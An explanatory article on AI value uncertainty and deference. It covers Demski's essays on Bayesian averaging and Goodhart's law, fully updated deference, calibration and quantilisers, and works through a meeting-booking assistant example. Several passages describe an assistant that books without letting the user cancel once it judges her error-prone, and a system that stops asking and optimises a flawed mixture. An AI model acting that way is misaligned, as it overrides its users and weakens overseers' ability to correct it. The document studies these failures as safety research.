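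Suppose the assistant is about to book a 9:00 meeting, and having no meeting is worth 0. Booking without permission yields −0.2 on average. If the assistant lets the user cancel, morning types keep the meeting and evening types cancel it, so the average rises to 0.6. The value of asking is calculated the same way, with the user's answer in place of the decision to keep or cancel.

An assistant has less reason to defer to people who make mistakes. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user is a morning type. Booking 9:00 without permission has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring has an expected utility of 0.9 − 1.1e. Once e exceeds about 18%, an assistant that maximises expected utility will book the meeting without letting her cancel it.

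### When the candidates are wrong

These arguments depend on the quality of the distribution. The *AISC team report*, from a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, accepts that maximising expected utility would be optimal if an agent's beliefs captured all the available information about its goals. Such an agent would already have allowed for the chance that its estimates were too high. The report doubts that anyone could build one, because starting probabilities are hard to specify, exact updating takes too much computation, and the actions that look best are often unlike those the designers have data on.

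Demski makes a broader objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which usually tracks a goal tends to stop doing so once someone optimises it hard. In the essay, Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian uncertainty overcomes one form of this problem. He asks why a weighted average of several slightly wrong utility functions would be safe to optimise if a single one is dangerous, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation than a single function before it also fails.

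Averaging also gives only a weak incentive to satisfy every candidate utility function. Suppose ten utility functions are equally likely. A moderate plan scores 0.8 under all of them, and an extreme plan scores 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth. The extreme plan has the higher mean, 0.9, so averaging favors it even if the tenth function is correct. When utilities run from 0 to 1, the correct function needs a weight above one half to guarantee that it has any influence on the choice.

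One commenter replied that this assumes utility rises roughly in line with resources. If people's real values include steep losses when something important is missing, averaging takes those losses into account. In the example, a utility of −20 instead of 0 under the tenth function would lower the extreme plan's mean to −1.1, and the system would choose the moderate plan. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help. He thought a more promising assumption was that all plausible candidates must fit the same evidence, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. He didn't think this assumption was enough by itself.

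The correct function may not be among the candidates. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of a target defined only by economic output and human survival. No function of those two variables would make a system value happiness, so uncertainty about how to weigh them doesn't help. Demski adds that without a correct candidate, Bayesian beliefs may never settle, however much evidence there is.

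The same commenter proposed solving this by defining people's utility as the result of a specified procedure, which guarantees that it is among the candidates. Another commenter argued that a weaker condition is enough: whenever people would veto a plan, at least one candidate must also reject it. This helps only if the system acts on that rejection, and a system that maximises the mean might not.

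Demski suggests that calibration is a better remedy than Bayesian updating for ordinary overestimates. A calibrated learner compares its estimates with results and corrects any consistent error. If options with an estimated utility above 0.99 average 0.5 in practice, it lowers those estimates and chooses something else. Calibration can't protect against extreme options that the learner has rarely or never encountered.

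### When questions stop being useful

The second commenter expected that asking questions would prevent most of these failures. If even one plausible utility function rates a plan very low, it is very valuable to find out whether that function is correct, so the system will ask. It should keep asking until the remaining candidates imply the same action or no question can distinguish between them.

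Demski replied that a system can't gather information without limit. At some point, the drawbacks of asking further questions outweigh the benefits, and the system then optimises whatever mixture of candidates remains. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The system defers while people can still teach it enough to justify asking, and it may stop deferring before its beliefs are correct.

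The assistant can reach this point after one question. Suppose each of the user's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and each question lowers utility by 0.1. If she says she is a morning type, the probability that she is one rises from 60% to 93%. A second question would then raise expected utility by only 0.093, less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the assistant books 9:00 despite a 7% chance that she is an evening type. If she says she is an evening type, a second answer couldn't change the choice of 17:00, so the assistant stops asking in that case too.

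Stopping there is reasonable for a meeting, but Demski is concerned with much more powerful systems that search through a very large number of plans. Candidates that fit the same human feedback will mostly agree about familiar plans and differ more about unfamiliar ones. A thorough search may therefore find a strange plan that most candidates score extremely highly and one scores as terrible. If the system averages the scores, the high ones can outweigh the terrible one.

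The commenter thought a well-calibrated system would be very uncertain about such plans and require strong evidence before giving them high scores. He also suggested forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below a set utility. This means asking the model for the 5% quantile, and he disliked that both numbers were arbitrary. Demski pointed to a different rule for combining the candidates, which raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Under this rule, the extreme plan above would score 0 and the moderate one 0.8. He expected the rule to have other problems, but it shows that averaging, not uncertainty itself, leads to sacrificing utility under one candidate to gain it under the others.

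Demski also favours limiting the search, as a quantiliser does. A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary plans, keeps the best few percent by estimated utility and picks one of those at random. Designers can keep a smaller percentage when they are more confident in the utility estimates. The commenter objected that the best 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would still be mostly worthless. Demski answered that a quantiliser draws from actions, such as a robot's possible motor commands, rather than states of the world. Even so, the method is safe only if plans drawn from the starting collection rarely do serious harm.
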